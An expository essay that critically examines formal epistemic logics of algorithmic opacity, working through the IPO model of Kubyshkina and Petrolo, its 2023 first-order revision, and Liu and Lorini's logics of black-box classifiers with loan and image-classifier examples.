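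If there are infinitely many worlds, the definition of belief can make an agent believe every statement, including contradictions. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018) give an example in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*. The worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the evidence sets are "at least 0", "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on. Any finite number of these sets overlap, so they form one scenario, but no number belongs to all of them. The agent therefore believes every statement, because there is no common world in which it could be false. Van Benthem and Pacuit had avoided this by allowing only finite models. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) reports that problem cases for their definition led other logicians to replace it. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *Justified Belief and the Topology of Evidence*, claim that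 their semantics generalises the older one and "in a sense improves on" it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo keep the older definition and do not exclude infinite models, though all their examples are finite.

### One operator for each component

In the formal IPO model, the variables a, b, c stand for inputs, which may be sentences, pictures or diagrams. The variables α, β, γ stand for procedures, and p, q, r for outputs. Kubyshkina and Petrolo assume that an output is always a statement, so an output variable is true or false in a world in the usual way. An input or a procedure isn't a statement, so they say that it "belongs to" a world. This most naturally means that the algorithm receives that input or uses that procedure in that world.

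Each operator applies to only one kind of variable. Ka means that the agent knows the input, □α that she has evidence for the procedure, and Bp that she believes the output. An algorithm with these components is opaque to her, in a given world, if and only if

¬Ka ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬Bp,

where ∨ means "or". It is transparent to her if and only if Ka, □α and Bp are all true.

Knowledge no longer implies evidence or belief in this language. In the original logic, Ka would imply □a and Ba, but here neither is a permitted formula, and Ka implies nothing about α or p. This suits the informal definition, which treats the components as separate. However, the language can't describe an agent who has some evidence for an input without knowing it, or an agent who knows a procedure.

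### Four worlds, four examples

Kubyshkina and Petrolo give one model of a transparent algorithm and three of opaque ones. Each model has four worlds, w, v₁, v₂ and v₃, where w is the actual world. In the transparent example, the agent's only evidence set is W. In the other three, she also has the set {w, v₁, v₂}, which rules out v₃.

| Example | a belongs to | α belongs to | p is true in | Result |
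|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | all four | all four | all four | nothing is missing |
| Input opacity | w, v₁, v₃ | w, v₁, v₂ | all four | Ka is false |
| Procedure opacity | all four | v₁ | all four | □α is false |
| Output opacity | all four | w, v₁, v₂ | w, v₁, v₃ | Bp is false |

In the transparent case, the input belongs to every world, so Ka is true. The procedure belongs to every world in the evidence set W, so □α is true. W is the only member of the only scenario, and p is true in every world in W, so Bp is true.

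In the opaque examples, the evidence sets W and {w, v₁, v₂} overlap, so they form one scenario, and their common worlds are w, v₁ and v₂. Bp is therefore true if p is true in those three worlds. □α is true if α belongs to the same three worlds, since any procedure that belongs to every world in W also belongs to these. Ka still requires a to belong to all four worlds.

In the case of input opacity, the input doesn't belong to v₂, so Ka is false. α belongs to w, v₁ and v₂, and p is true in all three, so □α and Bp are true.

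In procedure opacity, the procedure α belongs only to v₁. Both evidence sets contain w, where α is absent, so neither set supports α and □α is false. The input a belongs to all four worlds and the output p is true in all four, so Ka and Bp are true.

*Output opacity.* Bp is false because the output is false in v₂, one of the three common worlds. Ka and □α are true because the input belongs to all four worlds and the procedure belongs to w, v₁ and v₂.

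The results are correct and prove that each gap can occur without the other two, but the examples could test more of the logic. Because one evidence set lies inside the other, □ and B require the same three worlds, so swapping the two operators would not change the results. None of the examples contains conflicting evidence, although the underlying logic was built for agents who have it.

The example of procedure opacity is also oddly chosen. Since α doesn't belong to the actual world, the algorithm doesn't use it, and the agent is right to have no evidence for it. The interesting case is an agent who lacks evidence for the procedure that the algorithm does use, and a small change to the example provides it. If α belongs only to w, the algorithm uses it, but □α is still false because both evidence sets contain v₁, where α is absent.

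World v₂ in the example of output opacity is stranger, because the input and the procedure are the same as in the actual world but the output is false. This is impossible if p means that the classifier printed "refuse", since the lender's rule always gives the same label for the same values, but it is possible if p means that "refuse" is the correct label. The formal model allows either reading. It also cannot express that the agent knows that this input and this procedure lead to this output, because no operator can apply to a formula that mixes the three kinds of variable. Petrolo and colleagues later conceded that the 2022 framework leaves the relationship between the components implicit, and they tried to repair this with a richer logic.

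### Is one piece of evidence enough for a procedure?

□ for the procedure is the hardest of the three choices to defend. Suppose a loan officer has a manual that describes the lender's rule, but an engineer has emailed him that the lender no longer uses it. Like the auditor with the two audits, he has evidence for both α (the manual) and ¬α (the email). □α is true, so he has all the justification for the procedure that the IPO model requires. If his evidence about the output were equally divided, he would not believe the output, and the algorithm would be opaque to him.

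Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept that an agent can have evidence both for and against a procedure, because a procedure may be applicable in one context and not in another. That is true, but such evidence doesn't conflict. If the lender uses a rule for car loans and not for mortgages, both facts hold in the actual world, and the officer can believe both. The manual and the email do conflict, because they can't both be right about the same loan. One could treat the worlds themselves as contexts, and the paper does once describe K as access to the data "in all contexts". But the worlds would then no longer be alternatives of which only one is actual, and there would be no reason to use the notion of a scenario, which is meant to sort out what could be true together.

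Evidence addition makes the weakness plainer. In van Benthem and Pacuit's sense, an agent can add a claim to her evidence without believing it, as long as she agrees to take it into account. If the lender writes to the refused applicant that it uses procedure α, and she adds that claim to her evidence, □α immediately becomes true, even if she strongly suspects that the claim is false.

The operator is too demanding in other cases. The auditor with the three versions has used the date and the layout to work out correctly which version made the decision. If we treat that version as the procedure α, her pieces of evidence together establish it, but □α is false because no single piece does. So the algorithm is opaque to her, while it may be transparent to an officer with one manual and good reason to distrust it. She could make □α true by adding her own conclusion to her evidence, but she surely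 had the justification already.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo also say that having evidence for a procedure means having "an understanding of a particular way" of getting from input to output, but the truth condition doesn't require understanding. A person who learns from a trustworthy colleague that the lender uses a certain kind of network has evidence that it does, even if the name means nothing to her. Van Benthem and Pacuit admit that their framework keeps a "whiff" of *logical omniscience*, the assumption that agents see everything that follows from what they accept. If φ implies ψ, evidence for φ is automatically evidence for ψ. Suppose a developer has a printout of a network's billion weights. The weights determine how the network treats every possible case, so her evidence for the weights is also evidence for how it treats each case. The logic therefore can't represent a developer who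 has access to a network but can't survey it. Van Benthem and Pacuit suggest adding logics of awareness and inference where such limits matter.

Using B for the procedure would be better. It would correctly imply that the officer with the manual and the email does not believe that the lender uses the rule, and that the auditor believes that version 3 made the decision. It would not help with omniscience or the ten audits. A finer set of concepts might, and *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022) at least treats evidence and evidence-based justification as separate notions. Calling □ a form of justification conflates them.

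### Belief by habit

People often believe a computer's output out of habit. That isn't yet justification, which for Durán is a matter of forming a belief "in the proper manner". The formal model calculates an agent's beliefs from her evidence, but it doesn't restrict what she may accept as evidence. After ten years in the job, a loan officer might treat the word "refuse" on his screen as evidence that refusing is correct. If he has no evidence against it, then in the logic he believes the output, and under the IPO model this counts as justification.

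He may not even need the screen. In the transparent example, the agent's only evidence set is W, which gives her no information. She believes the output because it is true in every world in W, meaning that she considers no world where it is false. She could be a careful expert who has ruled out every source of error, or someone who has never imagined that the computer might be wrong. Both have the same model, so the algorithm is transparent to both.

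This result is uncomfortable, and later work by some of the same people makes it more so. In *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) treat never having thought about a proposition or considered it true as a kind of ignorance, and a good candidate for one that excuses a person morally. If the proposition is "this output is wrong", the same state of mind counts as a contribution to transparency in the IPO model.

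One possible remedy is to count only accurate evidence. In their 2018 paper, van Benthem and colleagues define an operator for what follows from all the agent's evidence sets that contain the actual world. They call such evidence "reliable", meaning that it is true on this occasion, whether or not its source has a good record. With this operator, the officer's habit would not support a wrong refusal, because his evidence would be false. But whatever follows from true evidence is true, so the operator would restore the truth requirement that Kubyshkina and Petrolo avoided by replacing knowledge with justification. The agent also couldn't detect transparency, since only an outside observer can tell which of her evidence sets contain the actual world. The officer's habit would still count whenever the refusal happened to be correct.

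The truth condition for B is also much stronger than Kubyshkina and Petrolo's explanation of it. They say Bp means that, once the agent has considered all her evidence for and against p, the truth of p is *consistent* with that evidence. In the example of the two audits, the claim that the classifier predicts well is consistent with one of the two scenarios, but the auditor doesn't believe it. To match the explanation, the condition would have to be ¬B¬p, meaning that she does not believe p to be false. Petrolo and colleagues adopted a condition of that form in 2023.

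### Knowing data that may be wrong

Kubyshkina and Petrolo apply K, the strongest of the three operators, to the data, where errors are perhaps most common. They explain that knowing the data here only means being aware of what the algorithm received, which is not the usual meaning of K. If the loan officer copies a namesake's default from the credit file, his entry is false, but the classifier did receive it. Ka is true as long as he considers no world where the classifier received something else.

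This makes sense of K as long as the officer is right about the input. But the actual world w is a member of W, so Ka can be true only if a belongs to w. If a flipped bit turns his "no default" into "default", his entry is not the classifier's input in the actual world, and Ka is false, however good his reasons for thinking that the machine received what he typed. He then has justification for the input under the informal definition but not under the formal one. The other two operators have no such requirement, so an agent can have evidence for a procedure the algorithm doesn't use and can believe an output that is false.

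K is also strict because it takes no account of evidence. Consider a variant of the paper's examples in which the input a belongs to w, v₁ and v₂ but not to v₃. The agent has evidence that rules out v₃, and she would believe a if it were an output. She still doesn't know a, because v₃ is in W. So an officer who has checked his entries twice on the screen lacks justification for the input if he considers a fault possible at all, even if he has good evidence against a fault. In their 2023 paper, Petrolo and colleagues themselves call the earlier treatment of input and output "overly idealized and simplified".

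The combined effect of the three choices is clearest in the two-world model of the audits. If a, α and p each hold in w and not in v, the agent stands in the same relation to all three, with one piece of evidence for each and one against. Yet in the IPO model she has justification for the procedure but not for the input or the output. Kubyshkina and Petrolo say how they read each operator, but they don't explain why a procedure should need so much less support than an input.

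### What the model leaves out

The formal definition replaces the time in the informal one with a world, and it has only one agent. The applicant, the loan officer and the developer would each need their own evidence sets, which can easily be labelled by person. They would also need separate sets of worlds, because K depends only on W, so if they shared one W they would all know exactly the same inputs. Van Benthem and Pacuit's work, which is mainly about how evidence changes, already provides tools for changes over time. Besides evidence addition, they define a *public announcement*, in which the agent treats a source as infallible and discards every world where its message is false. If a lender published its rule, the result might be either an evidence addition or a public announcement, depending on how much the applicant trusts the lender.

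Kubyshkina and Petrolo themselves name other tasks, including restating the IPO model in justification logic, which attaches an explicit reason to each belief. They say the next natural step is to find an axiom system for reasoning about opacity and prove that it is complete. Such a system consists of starting formulas and rules for deriving others from them. It is *sound* if it proves only formulas that are true in every world of every model, and *complete* if it proves all of those. Without such a system, a person can check whether an algorithm is opaque in a particular model, as in the four examples, but has no list of principles from which to derive general truths about opacity. Petrolo and colleagues still describe this as future work in 2023.

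The IPO model lacks a set of axioms that stays within its restricted language, but this gap is probably smaller than it sounds. Van Benthem and colleagues proved soundness and completeness for the original evidence logic. If we write A for K, every formula of the IPO model is also a formula of that logic, with the same truth condition. A formula about opacity is therefore true in every model exactly when the older axioms prove it. Van Benthem and colleagues also showed that the general version of their logic is decidable, so a computer could in principle determine whether any such formula is true in every model. However, a proof from the older axioms may use a formula such as □a, "the agent has evidence for the input", which has no meaning in the IPO model.

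## Does the logical model fit a trained classifier?

Petrolo and colleagues revised the model in 2023 because they found that its requirements for the input and output were too idealised and that it left the relation between the three components implicit. Their version weakens those requirements and uses *first-order logic*, which can describe individual cases and their properties.

In first-order logic, P(a) means that a has the property P, and ∀x means "for every x". Besides worlds and evidence sets, a model now has a *domain*, the set of cases someone might give the classifier. Each world specifies which cases have which properties. The operators □, B and K keep their truth conditions but can now apply to any formula. Unlike in the 2022 language, we can therefore write that an agent believes that *if* an applicant has certain values, the classifier refuses her.

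### Machine learning terms and the three components

In the 2023 version, the input is the *test set*, whose members are *data points* such as photographs or loan applications. The procedure consists of the training set and the trained model. The output is the test set with the model's labels added to its data points.

Petrolo and colleagues divide the model further into parameters, hyperparameters, a target and a mathematical function. They use "parameters" to mean the features the classifier uses, and "hyperparameters" to mean the significance it gives to each feature. Most developers instead call the learned weights parameters, and use "hyperparameters" for settings they choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. The target is the property the classifier is supposed to detect. In the lender's classifier, the features are steady income, past default and long residence,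 and their significance is 2, −1 and 1 respectively. The target is whether to accept, and the function adds up the weighted values and compares the sum with the threshold.

"Test set" is also an odd name for the input. The term usually means cases with known labels that developers keep out of the training to measure the classifier's accuracy. A new applicant doesn't belong to such a set, because nobody knows yet whether she will repay.

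The definitions have separate symbols only for the features and the target, not for the weights, the training set or the function. One symbol, R, stands for the whole process that turns an input into an output. An auditor may suspect, for example, that the training records contain hardly any people who have recently moved house, but she cannot state this using the definitions. The new version therefore represents the relation between the components, but little of the procedure's inner structure.

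### The definitions

Suppose the classifier uses the features P₁ to Pₘ. The *correct match* for a case a, written M(a), is a full description of a in the classifier's terms. It consists of Pⱼ(a) for each feature that a has and ¬Pⱼ(a) for each feature that it lacks, all joined by "and". T(a) is the target as applied to a. R(a, M(a), T(a)) then means that the process takes a, with its features correctly matched, to a result about the target.

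An agent has epistemic justification for each component under these conditions:

- **Input:** ¬K¬M(a) for every case a in the input. The agent does not rule out the correct match, which means that M(a) is true in at least one world in W.
- **Procedure:** ∀x□R(x, M(x), T(x)). For every possible case, the agent has an evidence set in which every world has the process taking that case to its result.
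- **Output:** ¬B¬R(a, M(a), T(a)) for every case a in the input. The agent does not disbelieve the result, which means that at least one scenario leaves open a world where the process produces it.

The input and output conditions are far weaker than in 2022, because a single suitable world is now enough for each.

The procedure condition is still demanding in that it covers every possible case, not just those in the input. However, the agent may have different evidence for each case, and R need not be the only process that could lead to the result.

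### A cat and a dog classifier

Petrolo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with their dog classifier, which checks whether the shape of the head (P₁), the shape of the nose (P₂) and the length of the whiskers (P₃) are like a dog's. An agent gives it a photograph of a cat, labelled a. The cat's head passes, but its nose and whiskers don't, so the correct match is P₁(a) ∧ ¬P₂(a) ∧ ¬P₃(a). The domain contains one other photograph, labelled b.

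The models have two worlds, the actual world w and another world w′. The agent's evidence sets are W and {w′}. These sets form one scenario, and w′ is the only world they share.

For the transparent classifier, the agent's evidence leaves open only the world w′. In w′, the cat has P₁ but not P₂ or P₃, the other photograph has all three features, and R holds for both. The agent doesn't rule out the correct match for the cat, because it is true in w′. She has evidence for the procedure, because the evidence set {w′} supports R for both photographs. She doesn't disbelieve the result either, because R holds for the cat in w′.

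*No justification for the input.* The cat lacks P₁ in both worlds, so the agent considers no world where the correct match is true. Petrolo and colleagues suggest this could happen because she doesn't know that the classifier uses the shape of the head, or because she is convinced that a cat's head can't pass for a dog's.

She has no justification for the procedure. R doesn't hold for b in w′, and both of her evidence sets contain w′, so neither supports R for b. She may have excellent evidence of how the classifier treats the cat, but none of how it would treat a wolf, for example.

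*No justification for the output.* R doesn't hold for the cat in either world, so she believes it doesn't. Petrolo and colleagues describe her as someone who sees the classifier label her cat as a dog and disbelieves the result.

### Justification without evidence

Someone can meet two of the weaker conditions without any evidence. Suppose an agent knows only that there are three yes/no features and two possible labels. The cat's photograph then has eight possible matches and may get either label, so she considers 16 worlds. Her only evidence set is W. The correct match is true in two of the 16 worlds, so she has justification for the input. The process leads from the correct match to "not a dog" in one of them, so she has justification for that output. She would also have had justification for "dog", because another world contains that result. Only the procedure condition fails, since W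 includes worlds where the process does something else.

Under the 2022 conditions, she would have lacked all three justifications, which is surely right for someone who knows nothing. The new output condition also gives the wrong result for an auditor with two contradictory reports. The auditor disbelieves neither "this classifier predicts well" nor "this classifier predicts badly", so if not disbelieving a claim were enough for justification, she would have justification for both.

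The input condition is even weaker than this example suggests, because no agent can fail it if we take the definition literally. Each sign in M(a) depends on whether a has the corresponding feature. If that means whether a has it in the actual world, M(a) is true in the actual world by construction. Since W always contains the actual world, no agent can rule M(a) out. The model of the missing input justification avoids this problem only by contradicting the story. In the story, the cat's head passes for a dog's, but in both worlds of the model, including the actual one, it doesn't, so the agent is right about the head.

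The output condition is redundant too, at least if there are finitely many worlds. Suppose the agent has evidence for R in the cat's case, meaning that R holds for the cat throughout one of the agent's evidence sets. That set belongs to some scenario. The scenario's sets share at least one world, and R holds for the cat in every world they share, so the agent doesn't disbelieve R in the cat's case. Since the procedure condition covers every case, anyone who meets it also meets the output condition. In the supposed example of a missing output justification, the procedure justification is therefore missing too, because R doesn't hold for the cat in any world and so no evidence set can support it.

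If there are finitely many worlds and the correct match is read literally, only the procedure condition can distinguish transparent classifiers from opaque ones. The formulas therefore don't support the claim that none of the three components reduces to another.

### One understood case is enough

The final definition also combines the three conditions incorrectly. It counts a classifier as opaque if, *for every* case in the input, the agent rules out the correct match, lacks evidence for the procedure or disbelieves the result. But each justification requires success in every case, so a single failure should be enough to make the classifier opaque.

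Two photographs, b and one of a cat, show the difference. I stipulate the correct match, as Petrolo and colleagues do in their own example. In both worlds, b has all three features, the cat photograph has none of them, and R holds for both. The agent rules out the correct match for the cat photograph, so she lacks justification for the input and the classifier should be opaque to her. But she doesn't rule out the correct match for b, has evidence for the procedure and doesn't disbelieve the result for b. Because of b alone, the final definition does not count the classifier as opaque.

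The classifier isn't transparent either, because Petrolo and colleagues require all three justifications for transparency. If the input contained 1,000 photographs and the agent ruled out the correct match for 999 of them, the remaining photograph would still prevent the classifier from counting as opaque. Replacing "for every case" with "for at least one case" would fix this.

### Other mistakes in the formulas

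The last clause of the final definition leaves out R, so B applies to a bare list of three items, which can't be true or false. Restoring R solves this. The explanation of the output condition also requires a world common to *all* scenarios, but conflicting scenarios have no common world. The formula requires only a world in one scenario, which is better.

Petrolo and colleagues call the features "mutually exclusive and exhaustive", which would mean that every case has exactly one of them. But b has all three in the transparent example, as one would expect of a photograph of a dog. The refused applicant has two of the lender's features, a steady income and a past default. Petrolo and colleagues probably meant full matches, which do fit the description. Three features give eight full matches, and every case has exactly one.

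A more technical problem is that R takes formulas as arguments. In the stated grammar, a predicate applies only to variables that stand for members of the domain, and the domain contains only photographs. R(a, M(a), T(a)) has a photograph in the first place but statements in the other two, so by the paper's own rules it is not a formula. (The grammar also lets a variable stand alone as a formula, although a photograph is neither true nor false.)

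One fix is to add the eight possible matches and the two labels to the domain as objects. If 100 is the match "head yes, nose no, whiskers no", then R(a, 100, *not a dog*) is an ordinary statement about three objects, and ∀x can range over the photographs alone.

This repair also removes an ambiguity about the target. The definitions always contain T(x) and never ¬T(x). If T(a) means that the photograph shows a dog, the definitions can't record the result "not a dog", and the transparent example does count the cat among the things that have the target property. If T(a) only stands for the question of whether the photograph shows a dog, the formula doesn't record the answer. With a separate object for each label, the formula always records the answer.

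These slips, including the "for every" in the final definition, leave the idea intact. But a change of notation won't fix the weak input and output conditions, because they assume that failing to rule something out is a way of being justified in believing it.

The output condition also concerns the wrong statement. Someone who sees her cat labelled "dog" doubts that the label is correct, not that the process produced it. A better formula would need separate predicates for the label a case receives and for whether that label is correct.

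### The refused applicant

A repaired version can use belief for all three components. Let s(x), d(x) and r(x) mean that the classifier received "yes" for steady income, past default and long residence. Let A(x) mean that it accepts x, and C(x) that its label for x is correct by the lender's own standard of acceptable risk. The applicant is a, and the domain also contains one specimen of each of the eight possible kinds of case. She has all three justifications if these formulas are true:

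- Input: B(s(a) ∧ d(a) ∧ ¬r(a))
- Procedure: B∀x(A(x) ↔ (s(x) ∧ (¬d(x) ∨ r(x))))
- Output: BC(a)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", so the procedure formula means that she believes the lender's rule. The formula doesn't require R, because the rule itself connects the features with the label.

Suppose she knows which three features the lender uses, although it hasn't told her that much. Each world specifies which of eight combinations of values the lender entered, which of 256 rules it applies, and whether refusing her is correct, so there are 4,096 worlds. She is certain that the classifier refused her, and half of the rules lead to refusal for any combination of values, so 2,048 worlds remain.

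The correct match is true in 256 of the worlds, and in all 256 the process leads from it to "refuse". Under the 2023 conditions, the applicant therefore has justification for the input and the output, even though she has only a letter saying she was unsuccessful. The repaired conditions require each statement to be true in every world her evidence leaves open. Suppose the lender sends her its rule, then the values it entered, and finally repayment figures that support the refusal, and she believes all of it.

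| What the applicant has | Worlds left | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 2,048 | no | no | no |
| The rule as well | 10 | no | yes | no |
| The entered values as well | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| The repayment figures as well | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The rule leaves ten worlds because five combinations of values lead to a refusal, and each refusal may be correct or incorrect. It removes more than 99% of the possibilities but fills only one of her three gaps.

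The developer's position shows what the move to first-order logic adds. She knows the rule and how past borrowers with each combination of values repaid, but not what is in this applicant's file. If she hears that the classifier refused the applicant, she still has to consider five combinations. Suppose the figures support a refusal for four of them, including the applicant's, but not for people with no steady income, no default and a long residence. Then she doesn't believe C(a), but she does believe

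(s(a) ∧ d(a) ∧ ¬r(a)) → C(a),

where → means "if … then". In other words, she believes that the refusal is correct if the applicant has these values. That is the conditional justification she ought to have.

Under the repaired conditions, as under the 2022 conditions, an officer lacks justification for the input if a machine fault has altered what he correctly entered. If justification shouldn't require truth, we can require only that, for each feature, he believes either that the classifier received "yes" or that it received "no". The procedure formula would need a similar change, so that belief in some complete rule is enough.

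### From three features to a network

The lender's classifier is an easy case because its features have names and its rule fits on one line. So is the dog classifier, since anyone can judge the shape of a nose in a photograph. But a real image network takes in pixel colours as numbers, and it may learn to detect properties that no language has a word for. An agent can hardly have beliefs about whether a photograph has P₁ if nobody can say what P₁ is. We could use single pixels as the features instead, but then the correct match would be a list of pixel values, and the agent could know the whole list without any idea of what the network computes from it.

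The logic also still has the problem of logical omniscience. Under the repaired conditions, a network's procedure would be transparent to a developer who believes a printout of its weights, even if she couldn't work out a single label by hand. Petrolo and colleagues say their definitions have to be more complex to apply to real machine learning systems. A repaired version is worth the added complexity for a short rule or a small decision tree, but not for a deep network, because it omits what makes such a network hard to understand.

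### What the authors did next

In *Prior to Trust* (2024), Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero draw a different conclusion from an example similar to the cat. A classifier that has done well in tests labels two photographs as wolves, but one shows a Siberian husky. A layperson and a dog trainer both know about the tests. The layperson accepts both labels. The trainer recognises the husky and rejects its label, but still regards the classifier as trustworthy, because nobody expected it to be perfect.

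The paper explains the difference with two notions of trust. An agent *trusts₁* a system if she has evidence that it behaves as she expects. She gets this evidence by testing whether the frequency of an output over a number of trials lies within an acceptable distance of its expected probability. If she expects the classifier to recognise 95 of 100 wolves and tolerates a difference of three, 93 is good enough. An agent *trusts₂* the system if she trusts₁ it and its output is also compatible with what she already believed. Both people trust₁ the classifier, but only the layperson trusts₂ it about the husky.

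Compatibility with earlier beliefs is close to not disbelieving the result, which was the entire output condition in 2023. Trust₂ also requires evidence, which that condition did not, so a person who knows nothing about the classifier can't have Trust₂. The example also distinguishes an error in one case from a defect in the agent's understanding of the system. By the reasoning of the cat example, the classifier would be opaque to the trainer because she can recognize a husky. But Petrolo and colleagues don't apply the distinction to their account of opacity, and they leave a formal framework for the two kinds of trust to future research.

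Their other work since then addresses related questions. Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) develop a possible-worlds semantics for judging whether probabilistic processes are trustworthy, which they present as preparation for a suitable epistemic logic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2024), in *Ignorance and its formal limits*, compare ways of representing ignorance and define some types that had no explicit formal treatment. The 2025 preprint by Kubyshkina and colleagues on ignorance as a moral excuse continues this research.

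None of these works gives the promised axiom system for opacity or corrects the 2023 definitions. The University of Milan's list of nine of Kubyshkina's publications from 2022 to 2024, *KUBYSHKINA, EKATERINA*, contains no later paper on opacity either. The list also omits the 2025 preprint, so an unlisted revision may exist.

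## What do other formal models of ignorance about a classifier capture?

The refused applicant in the previous section began with every rule the lender might be using and crossed rules off as she learned more. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, built a logic around that procedure. In their logic, a black box is a set of fully specified classifiers, and the agent can't tell which one is real. The logic has no evidence sets, unlike the IPO models, and nothing in it represents a justification. But it can express why a classifier refused someone and whether that person is in a position to know why.

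### A set of possible classifiers

A model consists of a set of inputs, each of which is a full list of yes/no feature values, and a set of candidate classifiers, each of which assigns one label to every input. Every formula is true or false at a pair (i, f), where i is the actual input and f is the actual classifier. For example, d is true at (i, f) if the input i contains a past default, and t(refuse) is true at (i, f) if f labels i "refuse". "Not" and "and" have their usual meanings. The logic has two operators, each of which varies one member of the pair:

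- □I φ is true at (i, f) if φ is true at (i′, f) for every input i′ in the model.
- □F φ is true at (i, f) if φ is true at (i, f′) for every candidate f′ in the model.

□I expresses general facts about the actual classifier. For instance, □I(¬s → t(refuse)) means that it refuses everyone without a steady income. □F expresses what the agent knows, because whatever holds under every candidate classifier also holds under the actual one. So □F□I(¬s → t(refuse)) means that the agent knows the classifier refuses everyone without a steady income.

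Suppose the applicant considers three rules possible. All three refuse anyone without a steady income, so the table covers only people who have one.

| Candidate rule | Default, short residence (the applicant) | No default, short residence | Default, long residence | No default, long residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and (not d or r) | refuse | accept | accept | accept |
| s and not d | refuse | accept | refuse | accept |
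| s and r | refuse | refuse | accept | accept |

One evaluates □I by reading along a row (adding the people without a steady income) and □F by reading down a column. The applicant's column contains only "refuse", so she knows the verdict and could have predicted it before the lender's letter arrived. The next two columns are mixed, so she doesn't know how the lender treats people who differ from her in only one of these respects.

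This logic covers only the procedure, one of the three components in the IPO model. Its axioms include p → □F p and ¬p → □F ¬p for every feature p, so the agent always knows the input. The language can't express whether a label is *correct*. For example, it can express that the applicant knows the lender's rule leads to a refusal, but not that she would fail to repay.

### What guarantees a decision, and what would change it

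A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the case's feature values that fixes the classifier's decision whatever the other features are. Many authors call it an *abductive explanation*. A *counterfactual explanation* is a smallest change to the case that would have changed the decision. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, builds a theory of explanation around questions of this kind: what the reason for a decision is, which minimal aspects of the case guarantee it, and which minimal changes would alter it. (Statistical methods of explanation mostly estimate how much each feature contributed.)

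*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) defines both notions for a *white box*, a classifier whose rule the agent knows completely. The definitions use an operator [X], where X is a set of features. The formula [X]φ is true if φ holds for every input that matches the actual input on the features in X.

The lender's real rule is s and (not d or r), and the sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal is {d, not r}: she has a past default and a short residence. These two values guarantee the decision because the classifier refuses her whatever her income. The set is minimal because neither value is enough alone. Among applicants with a steady income, the classifier accepts those with a short residence and no default, and those with a past default and a long residence.

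This rule gives two counterfactual explanations, because either "no default" or "long residence" would have led to acceptance. Liu and Lorini call these *contrastive* explanations, to distinguish them from true counterfactual statements that aren't minimal. "We would have accepted you with no default and a long residence" is true, but it makes the applicant's position sound worse than it is. They count a change as minimal if no part of it would have been enough by itself. A classifier can therefore have one minimal change that involves a single feature and another that involves three.

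Sufficient reasons and smallest changes constrain each other. The decision stays the same as long as all the values in one sufficient reason do, so a change can reverse the decision only if it alters something in *every* sufficient reason. Under a stricter rule, s and not d and r, either the default or the short residence alone would guarantee the refusal. There would then be two sufficient reasons, and the only smallest change would be to alter both features.

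Liu and Lorini's example is also about a loan. Their classifier accepts people who have a job and are either male or homeowners. It rejects Alice, who has a job but rents her flat. The sufficient reason is that she isn't male and doesn't own a home. Either being male or owning a home would have been enough for acceptance, but she could realistically act only on the second. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only *protected* features, such as gender, could have altered it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive explanations consists entirely of protected features, as one of Alice's does. The test covers only features that affect the classifier's label, so a lender could easily pass it by replacing gender with another feature that closely tracks gender.

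Yes/no features also make sufficient reasons look more informative than they often are. One of Darwiche's examples is a decision tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI) and answers "yes" for someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If an explanation may use only the intervals this person falls into, the reason is "aged 40 or over, with a BMI of at least 27 and under 30", which merely repeats the case. Darwiche's *general reason* may also use wider intervals, which gives "aged 18 or over with a BMI of at least 27, or aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25". Similarly, a general reason could tell a refused loan applicant that any income below a certain amount would have led to the refusal, rather than only that her exact income did.

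### A reason the applicant can't know

The applicant's three candidates all refuse her, but for different reasons.

| Candidate rule | Sufficient reason for her refusal | Smallest change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| s and (not d or r) | {d, not r} | no default, or a long residence |
| s and not d | {d} | no default |
| s and r | {not r} | a long residence |

In the black-box logic, an *objective* explanation is a sufficient reason under the actual classifier. A *subjective* explanation is a set of values that the agent knows to be a sufficient reason, so it must be a sufficient reason under every candidate classifier. The applicant's refusal has the objective explanation {d, not r}, but the refusal has no subjective explanation because no set of values appears in all three rows.

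Liu and Lorini show that if the number of inputs is finite, every decision has at least one objective sufficient reason, but the agent may be unable to identify any. In their example, a conference has accepted an author's paper. She knows that the selection program accepts papers that are significant, original, clear and anonymous, that it rejects any paper that isn't anonymous, and that extra merits never turn an acceptance into a rejection. These facts rule out all but 19 of the 65,536 possible rules for four yes/no features. Her paper is significant, original and anonymous, but unclear. One remaining rule accepts it for being original and anonymous, another for being significant and anonymous, and no single set of feature values is a sufficient reason under both.

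The author does know that a breach of anonymity is enough for rejection. (The formula Liu and Lorini print for this says that the breach explains the decision on *her* paper, which is anonymous. They must mean that she knows a general fact about the program.)

The loan applicant still knows something about the rule. A default and a short residence together guarantee refusal under all three candidates, so she knows that some part of {d, not r} is the sufficient reason. She also knows that someone with a steady income, no default and a long residence would get the loan. Dropping the requirement of minimality would allow the explanation "your default and your short residence guaranteed it", which is true under every candidate but doesn't tell her whether staying at her current address would help. She can't undo the default, and under one of the candidates a longer residence would achieve nothing.

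### Learning from other people's outcomes

New information about the classifier lets the agent rule out candidates. The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ holds once the agent has discarded every classifier for which φ fails on some input. All inputs remain in the model, whereas a public announcement in van Benthem and Pacuit's sense removes whole worlds.

Suppose the applicant hears that the lender accepted a colleague with a steady income, no default and a short residence. The rule "s and r" would have refused him, so she discards it. Then she hears that the lender accepted a neighbour with a steady income, a default and a long residence. This eliminates "s and not d" and leaves only the real rule. She now knows the sufficient reason for her refusal and that a long residence would be enough to change the decision.

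No other case could have helped her, because the three rules agree about everyone else. If the lender had refused the colleague, "s and r" would have been the only possible rule left, and she wouldn't have needed to hear about the neighbour.

She needed so few outcomes mainly because she started with a short list of rules. If she had started with all 128 rules that would refuse someone with her values, each further outcome would only have halved the number, and she would have needed the outcomes for all seven other kinds of case to identify the rule.

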